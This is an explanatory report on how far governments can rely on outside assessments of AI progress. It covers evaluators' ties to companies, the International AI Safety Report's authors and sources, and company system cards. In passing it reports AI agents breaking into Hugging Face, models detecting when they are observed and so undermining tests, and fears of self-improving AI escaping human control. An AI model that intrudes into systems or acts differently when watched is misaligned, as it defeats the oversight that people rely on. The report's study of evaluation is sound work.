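# How Independent Are the Independent Assessments of AI Progress That Governments Use?

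## What governments want to check, and what independence means

Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence, or just prepare for it, need to know how capable AI systems are and how quickly they are improving. Much of what officials hear about this comes from the leaders of the companies that build the systems, chiefly OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Executive claims are these leaders' public statements about how fast AI is advancing or when some capability will arrive. Officials can compare these claims with assessments, which are reports, tests and measurements by someone other than the company's leaders. University groups, small non-profit testing organisations, consultancies and government institutes all produce assessments.

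In *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI* (October 2023), Sunak said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and warned against relying on them "marking their own homework". In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science described third-party evaluators as "crucial" to trusted adoption of advanced AI in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, a joint text from nine countries and the European Union. But many of these evaluators depend on AI companies. They test models that the companies give them access to, they recruit from the same small pool of experts, and some take the companies' money. Others rely on grants from donors who worry about AI risk. Officials therefore have to work out how much of a check an outside assessment provides.

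### The claims that officials face in 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors. This is called recursive self-improvement, and Amodei wrote that it was "starting to happen" across the industry. Many safety experts fear that it could feed on itself and cause an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems advance beyond human control (Fortune, 2026). In July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI was "surpassing human capabilities in domain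 after domain".

In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that "based on internal results" he strongly expected that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He hedged the claim and gave no date. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) put it more firmly, saying it would not be long until AI models could improve themselves without human intervention. An official who follows the subject through the press may therefore try to check a stronger claim than the one Pachocki made.

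The most specific target dates from the autumn of 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on the same day as Pachocki's essay, reported "strong progress" toward the 2028 target. It also announced that the company had already built the intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said it had met this goal "according to our measurements", which the post calls preliminary.

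Some of these claims are easier to check than others. The intern claim is about the present and comes with a definition, so someone with enough access could test it. "Drastically faster" describes a rate, but Amodei gave no unit for it. The 2028 target is a forecast, and OpenAI did not specify a test for whether it has succeeded when the target month arrives. For now, officials can examine only the evidence behind the forecast.

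Those making the claims also want governments to regulate AI development. Amodei wants laws on testing, auditing and the pace of development, and has promised to let outside evaluators into his own company. Pachocki wants governments to mandate safety bars for continued development, and OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. A government may write rules for a situation that does not exist if it believes the claims too readily, or lack rules when it needs them if it dismisses them.

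### Why an official cannot check them alone

The companies hold the models, the training data and the internal results. Pachocki did not publish the results behind his expectation. OpenAI's figures on its own research come from records of how its staff use AI agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* combines public benchmarks with "previously unreported data from within Anthropic". Outsiders can read the summaries but cannot check them against the records.

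Regulators have to rely on public signals, which *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists as leaderboards, technical reports, audits, incident reports and press coverage. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, whether its result holds in other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. A company may also use its strongest system only internally, so tests of its public products would miss it. Several of Brundage's co-authors work at organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain from a larger market for audits, so their case for auditing deserves more suspicion than their account of these gaps, which the companies' own documents support.

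Four terms recur in the evidence that officials do see. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. HumanEval, an early one, consists of short programming problems, and a model earns credit for a problem when its code passes the tests. According to Pachocki, current training methods improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. Scores on any benchmark can therefore rise faster than general ability, even if nobody cheats.

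A time horizon expresses a model's results on tasks as a length of time. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. At a higher success rate, such as 80%, its horizon is shorter.

A system card is the document in which a company reports its tests of a model at release. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, for example, it reported that the model met the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, a threshold the company set itself. A model that meets it can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. System cards can give few details of how a company reached its results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

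Pre-deployment access is permission for an outsider to test a model before its public release. SecureBio, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do in biology, had such access to Astra.

### Five kinds of tie

A tie is any link that gives the assessed company, or another interested party, influence over an assessment. Data and access come first because an assessment is often impossible without them. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR reported that SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit. A shorter test is more likely to miss something the model can do. The version of the model matters as much as the time. SecureBio asks companies for copies without safety filters, because a model that refuses dangerous questions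 can look like one that doesn't know the answers.

An assessor who depends on a company's fees may tone down a bad result to keep the client. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor may wonder after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?" Contracts can rule out payment that depends on the result, as SecureBio's do. Brundage and colleagues think this is not enough, since an auditor may still suspect that the next contract depends on a favourable finding. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below that share, because there are so few leading AI companies to audit.

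Evaluators' personal ties can also affect their independence. An evaluator who used to work at the company, holds shares in it or lives with someone who does may give it the benefit of the doubt on an ambiguous result. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on safety assurance in the nuclear industry, told NPR that expertise more or less guarantees such ties, because people who know enough have had overlapping careers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit and require a waiting period for moves between auditor and company. They would let recent company employees contribute narrow technical work, because excluding everyone with a stake could leave too few qualified auditors.

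Whoever controls a test can affect the result before anyone runs a model. A company that chooses the tasks can pick ones its model does well. If it only sees them in advance, it can train on them, which raises the score without improving the underlying ability. At a workshop covered by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence objected to the standard practice in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". To guard against training on the test, SecureBio keeps a holdout set of problems that it shares with no one outside the organisation. A model that does much better on the shared problems than on the holdout was probably trained on the shared ones. The companies also receive only summary scores, which makes it harder to train for particular questions.

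The fifth tie is control of publication. A company with a redaction right, the contractual power to remove passages from an outsider's report, could delete a passage reporting its model's failure. SecureBio lets companies mark confidential business information before it publishes, but does not let them hide poor performance, and it promises to state whether a redaction affects its conclusions. Readers have to take SecureBio's word for that because they can't see the deleted text.

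A single contract can create several of these ties. Brundage and colleagues describe individually negotiated agreements, whose terms are rarely public, that let developers substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting non-profit, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms". He has campaigned for stronger oversight, but the four days with Astra suggest that his description is close to accurate.

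### Independence and accuracy are different things

None of these ties makes a result false. A company's staff can run a model for months with every setting available to them, and may well know its abilities better than any outsider. Brundage and colleagues write that company statements draw on insider access but lack credibility, while outsiders may be free of conflicts but lack the access to judge. An academic with no links to the industry who tests the public version of a model through its website is about as independent as an assessor can be, but can still miss a capability that the company's filters hide.

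Independent testers also face problems that independence can't solve. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR how hard it is to make results hold outside the specific settings of a test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that models increasingly detect when they are being observed, which undermines tests of how they behave unobserved. Dave and colleagues simulated the market for AI models on a computer. When the simulated evaluators moved from public tests to private ones, the gap between benchmark scores and users' satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks but grew on a few. The simulation was designed to generate hypotheses, so it isn't evidence about real products, but it does show how a well-guarded test can still measure the wrong thing.

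Independence lets people rely on a result without checking it. If a company publishes a mathematical proof that anyone can verify line by line, its motives hardly matter. Few claims about AI progress can be verified this way, so an official reading a score has to trust whoever produced it.

An assessor's bias toward confirming claims makes its confirmations less informative. Suppose an official thinks an executive's claim has an even chance of being true, and an assessor with no ties judges such claims correctly nine times in ten, whether they are true or false. If that assessor confirms the claim, the official should raise its probability to 90%. Now suppose instead that the assessor leans toward yes, confirming 99% of true claims but also 60% of false ones. Its confirmation should raise the probability only to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.60), or about 62%, even though it recognises true claims more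 reliably than the first assessor.

A rejection from the leaning assessor is very informative. It takes the probability down to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.40), about 2%, compared with 10% after a rejection from the assessor with no ties. The figures are invented, but in general a finding that goes against the assessor's interest deserves extra weight. To apply this, an official has to know which finding would serve the assessor's interest.

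### Which way interests push

AI companies have reasons to understate what their systems can do, but also to overstate it, because investors pay for capability. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a possible share offering, and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had raised $20 billion, while the leaders of both were endorsing a slower pace. In his newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that some readers took the warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", though Alberto himself chose to take it at face value. The timing doesn't show whether the warning was sincere, because even a sincere warning about very powerful AI would advertise the company that makes it.

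Regulators give companies the opposite reason, to look harmless, and a finding of danger can disrupt a company's work immediately. On 7 August, after preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI confined the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power that its researchers devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to OpenAI. Work on other models offset about 85% of the drop, so the disruption was smaller than that figure suggests. Even so, a company that wants to avoid such restrictions has a motive to test less hard for dangerous abilities, or to give outsiders less time to find them. OpenAI published the finding anyway, which counts in its favour, although a "Critical" finding also signals to customers that the model is very good.

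The same company can therefore have reason to overstate how well its models do research and to understate how well they help an attacker. An official reading a system card has to consider the company's incentives separately for each capability.

Donors have leanings too. People who give money to reduce the risks of AI have usually already concluded that AI may soon become very powerful, and they may find researchers who expect fast progress more persuasive and more worth funding. This can shape which assessments exist even if no one instructs the grantees. The bias is sincere and not motivated by a share price, but it can favor the same view of the speed of progress that companies present to investors.

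That matters when an official counts sources. If a second assessor with the same lean toward yes confirms the claim in the calculation above, and the two make their mistakes independently, the probability that the claim is true rises from 62% to about 73%. Confirmation from a single assessor with no ties would have raised it well above that. If both assessors are wrong about the same claims, because they use the same data or start from the same view of where AI is heading, the second confirmation adds nothing.

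## The International AI Safety Report: who wrote it and where its figures come from

An official who wants a single document to compare with the companies' claims will probably use the *International AI Safety Report*. Its second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) summarised research that others had published before December 2025, with more than 600 references. The report's independence therefore depends on who wrote it and who made the measurements it reports.

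### How the report came about

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared account of what scientists know about the most capable AI systems. The British government commissioned it, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology publishes it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project. Of the 14 people in the secretariat, nine work at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, and five work at Mila, a Quebec research institute to which Bengio also belongs.

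Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on Bengio's website, that 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated a member of an advisory panel. The panel, senior academics, companies and civil society organisations gave technical feedback on a draft, but none of them could insist on a change. The writers took up comments "where appropriate", and Bengio had "ultimate responsibility" for the text.

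Bengio and colleagues write that the writing team "jointly had full discretion over its content". If so, the government that commissioned the report could not delete an awkward finding. But the writers still have their own links to AI companies, and the companies still influence the research the report cites. A secretariat can also shape a report without a veto, for example by suggesting reviewers or setting deadlines, and readers can't see how much of that happened. This matters because the UK institute needs the companies' cooperation to test their models.

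In their introduction, Bengio and colleagues count the advisory panel among "over 100 independent experts", although governments nominated most of its members. Inside Privacy reported that over 100 experts had written the report, but the contributors' page names only Bengio and 33 writers. *International AI safety report 2026*, a web page that the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources updated in June 2026, credits the text to independent experts. It also names Australia's own panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO, and four Australian organisations that contributed. A government may therefore have helped review the outside advice it consults, though this tie is weak because the panel had no veto.

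### The writers, the reviewers and their interests

None of the 33 writers lists an AI company as an employer. About half work at universities or public research institutes, and most of the others at think tanks and non-profits. Some of these smaller organisations have a stake in the subject. Anson Ho works at Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models and built a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI funding. Charlotte Stix works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour and depends on companies for early access. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar work at Forethought, which studies how very powerful AI could change society.

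Several writers had to summarise their own research. Davidson co-wrote *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which the report cites on whether AI could speed up its own development. Ho co-wrote the estimate it uses for how quickly training methods become more efficient. This is hard to avoid in a small field, and the report also includes the objection to Davidson's idea that slow, large experiments might limit such a process. But officials shouldn't treat the report as an independent check on Epoch's numbers, since an Epoch employee helped to write it.

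The contributors' page also shows only current affiliations, not earlier work. It places David Duvenaud at the University of Toronto, but he co-authored *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models*, which Anthropic published in 2024. It describes Girish Sastry as independent, but he co-authored the 2021 OpenAI paper that introduced HumanEval, an early programming benchmark. Neither fact is a reason to distrust them, and experience inside a company probably makes them better judges of its claims. Robin Bloomfield described overlapping careers like these to NPR.

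Eighteen companies reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies can correct mistakes that outsiders would miss, but they can also press for gentler wording. The acknowledgements name the companies but don't list the changes they requested, so readers can't tell whether they did either. Company review did not keep out every unwelcome point. Bengio and colleagues write that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and that tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

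About 30 civil society organisations also commented. Five of them, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and SaferAI, had a staff member among the writers, so their reviews were partly internal. The informal reviewers included Miles Brundage, who led the work on auditing described earlier, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google.

Some contributors doubt that AI will change society as quickly as the companies expect. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton was one of the writers, and his colleague Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations and regulators take years to adapt however fast the technology improves. The report presents both this view and the possibility that adoption will speed up once firms see clear gains. The senior advisers also included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned that AI could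 escape human control. Such a mixed group is less likely to favour a single reading of the evidence, but the sceptics had the same few datasets on the speed of progress as everyone else.

The list of contributors, the acknowledgements and the account of how the team worked include no declaration of interests. Readers can't learn from these pages who owns shares in an AI company, who has consulted for one, or whose employer relies on a single donor.

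Bengio's own connections matter most because he had the final say on the report. In September 2026, seven months after its publication, he co-signed a paper on an intelligence explosion with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper came too late to influence the report, co-signing is not a financial tie, and all three may only have read the evidence in the same way. But an official who wants a separate view on Pachocki's forecast of recursive self-improvement should not treat Bengio's agreement with him as independent.

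### Tracing four statements to their sources

Unlike many assessments, the International AI Safety Report puts an asterisk in its reference list beside any work that a for-profit AI company published, or that has more than half of its authors at such a company. An official can look up the reference for a statement and see whether the industry produced the evidence.

The marking is useful but incomplete. Bengio and colleagues write in their section on current capabilities that AI systems can be more accurate than physicians in certain simulated settings. They cite two *Nature* papers for this, and neither has an asterisk, although Google employees wrote most of both. The rule also doesn't account for money or access, so a non-profit that could not have done its study without a company's help gets no asterisk.

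Bengio and colleagues include a "Key developments" page that summarises what changed during 2025. Three of four prominent statements on that page trace back to company documents.

The exception concerns programming. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can now "reliably" do some programming jobs that take a person around 30 minutes, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The figure comes from METR, a non-profit that compares AI models with skilled people on tasks of different lengths. "Reliably" here means about 80% of the time. Elsewhere, the report cites the same research for a 50% success rate on tasks lasting just over two hours. Someone could therefore accurately cite METR for either 25 minutes or two hours, depending on the success rate they chose.

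An outsider could repeat this measurement, at some expense, with a set of programming tasks, skilled people to time on them, and access to the models. A new set of tasks would give a somewhat different number, but it would show whether the trend holds. Bengio and colleagues warn that the existing tasks may overstate progress because they leave out, for example, incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others.

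METR has also published results that show AI's limits. In one study, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly on complex tasks when they used AI, though they believed it had made them faster. In another, an agent wrote code that worked but needed a lot of human effort before it could be used in a real project. An organisation that wanted to exaggerate AI's abilities would have had little reason to publish either study.

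The report's estimate of usage is much harder to check. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use "leading AI systems" every week. Their source is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper that OpenAI published, and in the section on manipulation they attribute the same figure to ChatGPT alone. OpenAI counted its own users, and only OpenAI has the records. It might have counted a person with two accounts twice. Outsiders can survey a sample of the public to see whether OpenAI's total is plausible, but they can't confirm it that way. Economists ran such a survey for a study that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published in 2024. David Deming worked on both that study and OpenAI's paper.

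This hardly matters for most policy purposes, because the decisions would be the same if the true figure were 600 million. It matters more to investors, and OpenAI has a reason to show them a large number.

Third, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They cite five documents that the companies published about their own models, two each from OpenAI and Anthropic and one from Google. OpenAI called its decision precautionary and acknowledged that it lacked "definitive evidence". Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 for a similar reason. A Google model triggered an early warning that the company had built into its own safety rules.

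Anyone can check that the safeguards exist, for example by asking the models questions they ought to refuse. The reason for adding them is harder for outsiders to check. "Could not rule out" is a judgement against a threshold that each company wrote for itself. A company could equally reach that judgement because its model came very close to being dangerous or because it tested too little to know. To tell which, an outsider would need the unfiltered access that SecureBio asks for and enough time to use it.

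The best test of whether AI helps people acquire weapons would be an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others with only the internet. Anthropic reported one such study in the system card for Claude Opus 4, and it found that AI helped substantially with harmless tasks chosen to resemble steps in acquiring a weapon. Earlier studies by RAND, a research institute, and by OpenAI found little or no effect, but they were small and used older models. So the most alarming result came from a company testing its own product, and the AI companies still had the most relevant data.

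There is some outside evidence on knowledge, as opposed to practical ability. *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Jasper Götting and colleagues, found that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists at solving problems with laboratory procedures. The reference has no asterisk, although Götting and his co-author Seth Donoughe reviewed the report informally.

The fourth statement is that criminals and groups linked to states use AI in cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues openly attribute this finding to "security analyses by AI companies" and cite threat reports from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the most striking of these, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical points.

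Outsiders cannot reproduce this kind of finding. Anthropic saw the attacker's instructions because they passed through its own systems, and it decided what to publish. Victims and intelligence agencies could confirm that an attack took place, but would struggle to say how much of the work the AI did. The report quotes similar accounts from Microsoft and CrowdStrike, which sell protection against such attacks. Bengio and colleagues cite both Google and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, for the more modest conclusion that AI has mostly sped up existing methods of attack. That conclusion is better supported than the Anthropic figure because ENISA has no product to sell.

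The report's executive summary also makes a result from the chapter on cyberattacks sound more impressive than it was. According to the chapter, an AI system in a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. The summary describes these as 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software", which sounds as if the AI found most of the flaws that programmers had left by accident. Nothing suggests that anyone's ties caused this error in summarising, but an official who reads only the summary would still overestimate what the AI could do.

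### The forecasts to 2030

Executives' claims are often about the future, so officials may hope to check them against the report's forecasts. The OECD worked with Bengio and colleagues on four scenarios for 2030. If progress stalls, AI systems still need people to guide and review them. If it slows, they resemble useful assistants. If it continues at its recent rate, they can do many professional computer tasks that take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at intellectual work in general.

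According to the OECD's analysis, all four scenarios are plausible, and the report assigns them no probabilities. They are therefore of little use for checking any particular executive's claims, since they are compatible both with Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up its own development and with the view that progress will soon stop. They do count against dismissing the executives' forecasts as impossible.

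The OECD doesn't sell AI, but its scenario of continued progress cites METR and Epoch AI, and the scenario's milestone is close to what METR's trend predicts. According to the report, the length of programming task that AI completes 80% of the time has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, growing from half an hour to a working month of 160 hours would take a little over eight doublings, or about 58 months, which is late 2030 if counted from December 2025.

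If the task length doubles every seven months, it grows from half an hour at the end of 2025 to about seven working days by the end of 2029. If it doubles every four months, it reaches roughly 2,000 hours, or a working year. Modest differences in the measured trend, which comes from one organisation, therefore produce very different forecasts. Bengio and colleagues add that an 80% success rate is probably too low for unsupervised work in many professions.

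The report relies heavily on Epoch AI for the inputs to AI progress. Epoch is the source for the growth in computing power used to train the largest models, about fivefold a year, and for the analysis of whether chips and energy could sustain that growth until 2030. Epoch's researchers also estimated the growth of training data and the gains from better methods. Their estimate of the gains from better methods is very uncertain. The central figure is threefold a year, but they could not rule out anything between twofold and sixfold. Over five years, that range compounds to a gain of between 32-fold and nearly 8,000-fold.

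The International AI Safety Report gives two different forecasts of how much the computing power for the largest models could grow by 2030. The figure is 125-fold in the section's key points and roughly 3,000-fold within the next two pages. Fivefold annual growth gives 125-fold after three years and about 3,000-fold after five, which may be how the two numbers arose. The report does not explain the difference, and an official quoting it could use either figure.

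Another set of forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that surveys experts and is partly funded by donors concerned about AI risk. Its panel of experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath by 2027, and 75% by 2030. FrontierMath is Epoch's benchmark, so even this forecast uses an Epoch measure. But it is easier to check than the OECD's scenarios because it includes dates and scores, so anyone can later see how wrong the experts were and in which direction.

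METR also ran a pilot survey on recursive self-improvement, the claim that officials most need to check. It asked forecasters how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer from AI experts was 20%. Superforecasters, who have a good record of predicting many kinds of events, gave 8%. Bengio and colleagues report that the estimate rose to 18% if AI could do month-long research projects better than people. This is presumably the superforecasters' estimate, since the experts started at 20%.

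The gap between 20% and 8% may reflect what the experts know about AI, or the views that drew them to the field. A survey can't separate these two explanations. The report's direct evidence on AI R&D automation is also limited. In an experiment by METR, agents did better than people on research engineering tasks when each had two hours, but worse when each had eight. Real research involves vaguer goals and long waits for results, so neither result shows how much AI would speed it up.

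The report's evidence also ends in December 2025, months before Amodei wrote in September 2026 that progress had become drastically faster since the summer. Officials can learn from the report what was plausible beforehand, but a yearly assessment can't test a claim about the past few months.

### The UN panel and Stanford's AI Index

The United Nations has created a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Soon after the panel published a preliminary report in 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticized its independence in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They listed its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with wealth from the technology sector. The panel had not said how much each gave or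 on what conditions, and it had published no declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel, but they objected that the panel asked the public to trust its members without offering a way to check them.

Tucker and colleagues raised the issue of influence from governments as well as companies. The UN's member states appointed its AI panel from the Secretary-General's shortlist, and the panel's secretariat is part of a UN office that has its own policy mandate. Tucker and colleagues compared the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They could not tell whether the AI panel's reports would face anything similar. The *International AI Safety Report* is in a better position on this point because its writers have publicly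 claimed the final say.

The report is no better on declared interests. Tucker and colleagues describe several ways scientific bodies handle these. The European Medicines Agency lets the public search its experts' declarations. The World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The climate panel keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. A confidential review would suit AI researchers who don't want to publish their finances, though readers would have to trust the committee. Tucker and colleagues prefer full publication, with rules on when a member must step aside.

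The critics also have interests, which they declared. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation support their research group. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, disclosed that it had also taken money from the Omidyar Network. These disclosures took a few lines, which suggests that declaring interests need not be burdensome.

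Tucker and colleagues criticised the UN panel most sharply for its evidence. The panel had warned that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Yet its claims about AI's abilities relied on benchmark scores and on the doubling time of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, which Tucker and colleagues say come from developers or organisations close to them. They wanted the panel to explain how it corrects for this. The asterisks in Bengio and colleagues' references partly address the problem by showing readers where to be careful.

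Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of AI data, has had closer ties to AI companies. Jack Clark of Anthropic co-directed its steering committee for several years, and Manyika of Google co-wrote the 2025 edition. Past editions have named Google and OpenAI as supporting partners. The Index mostly gathers figures that others have published, so a committee member could have only limited influence on any single number. It would be easier to influence which figures are included, and an AI company would benefit from a selection that favours rapidly rising scores.

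The Index also shares contributors with the *International AI Safety Report*. Nestor Maslej, first author of the Index's 2025 edition, was one of the report's core writers, and Manyika and another Index author, Raymond Perrault, reviewed drafts informally. The report cites the Index as an existing summary of the field. If the two agree, part of the reason is that some of the same people worked on both.

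### How much several reports are worth

As with the two assessors in the earlier calculation, agreement among five reports adds little if they share the same mistakes, for instance because all five use the same figure from METR. An official who reads five similar estimates of progress may therefore feel much surer than the evidence justifies.

A standard formula from statistics puts a number on this. Suppose that *n* assessments estimate the same quantity and are equally accurate on average. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two of them, where 0 means that their mistakes are unrelated and 1 means that they make exactly the same ones. Averaging the assessments cancels out unrelated mistakes but leaves the shared ones in place. The average is then only as accurate as the average of this many unrelated assessments:

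n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With five assessments and a correlation of 0.7, this is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.7), or about 1.3, so the five reports together are worth little more than one. The 0.7 is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation for reports on AI. If it were 0.3, the five would count as about 2.3, so the conclusion depends a good deal on how strongly the reports are correlated.

More reports of the same kind would barely help. At a correlation of 0.7, even 100 of them count as only about 1.4 independent reports. Adding one report whose errors are unrelated to those of the others would raise the count for the original five from 1.3 to 2.3, if the official gives it enough weight. The best weighting would give the new report about 43% and divide the rest among the other five. An official who averaged all six would give it 17% and lose much of its value.

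How correlated the errors of two sources are depends on the question. The report and the OECD's scenarios both depend on METR for how fast AI agents are improving at long tasks, so their errors on that question are probably highly correlated. On the number of people who use AI, a public survey and OpenAI's user records could be wrong for quite different reasons, so their agreement would be stronger evidence. Two reports with the same source are close to one piece of evidence, even if different people wrote them. An official can get a rough idea of the correlation by tracing the main figure in each report to its original source, which the asterisks and reference numbers make possible here.

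## The companies' own measurements

The AI figures that officials use often come from system cards, in which companies report tests of their own models. In 2026 companies also began to publish measurements of how much of their research AI does, which nobody outside the companies can observe. Anthropic argued in June that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that measuring this takes "direct evidence from within AI companies". It has a point, but officials then depend on the companies for the numbers they need to check the companies' claims.

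### Who runs the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or roughly two per card.

There are few outside evaluators, and the same ones work with several developers. Some take money from a developer whose models they help to evaluate. Much of the evaluators' funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. But funders who know the field will tend to pick the same few competent groups without coordinating, so this concentration shows that evaluators share funders but not that the funders influence their findings.

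Brundage and colleagues also describe a small field, naming four specialised private evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) as examples, alongside a few government agencies. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

Epoch AI, an outside evaluator whose data fills much of the *International AI Safety Report*, has AI developers among its clients. It publishes a list of the organisations it has worked with, though it may leave out engagements under $30,000. The list includes Google DeepMind, for model evaluations in 2025, and OpenAI, for several projects on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for. It also includes METR and the British department that publishes the report. Such disclosures help researchers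 map the funding.

The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so a hidden payment would make an evaluator look more independent than it is. A company may also commission an outside test and leave it out of the system card, which would make outside testing look less extensive than it is. A count also gives the same weight to a month of work by specialists as to an automated test that takes an afternoon.

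The 68% also depends on how one classifies a test that outsiders wrote and the company ran. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a public benchmark of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of them and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 problems, removed the planning tool and turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning. It turned the reasoning back on for Opus 4.6. From o3-mini onwards, OpenAI reported results on 477 problems.

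These choices can change a score by several points. A model that solves 80% of 477 problems would score about 76% on the full set of 500 if it failed all 23 missing problems, and about 81% if it solved them all. That difference could reverse the order of two close competitors, even if both companies report honestly.

Companies also choose which subjects to test. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 company release reports and 248 outside sources, and drew on interviews with developers. It found that companies' reporting on topics such as bias, privacy and environmental costs was sparse, often superficial and, in some areas, declining. Those topics differ from capability, but the finding is a reason to check what a system card omits as well as what it includes.

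Company figures also reach officials through government publications, which don't always make the source obvious. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* repeats OpenAI's count of its own weekly users.

### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* appeared in September 2026, five days after Amodei called for a slower pace. It included a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs.

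The scale comes from Epoch AI, whose researchers divided an AI company's research work into six categories and more than 60 tasks. They based the list on published literature and brainstorming and called it their best first attempt. They then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much they thought current AI automates it.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI plays no part in the work at level 0. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5 it would identify a problem, work out what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution with no human involvement.

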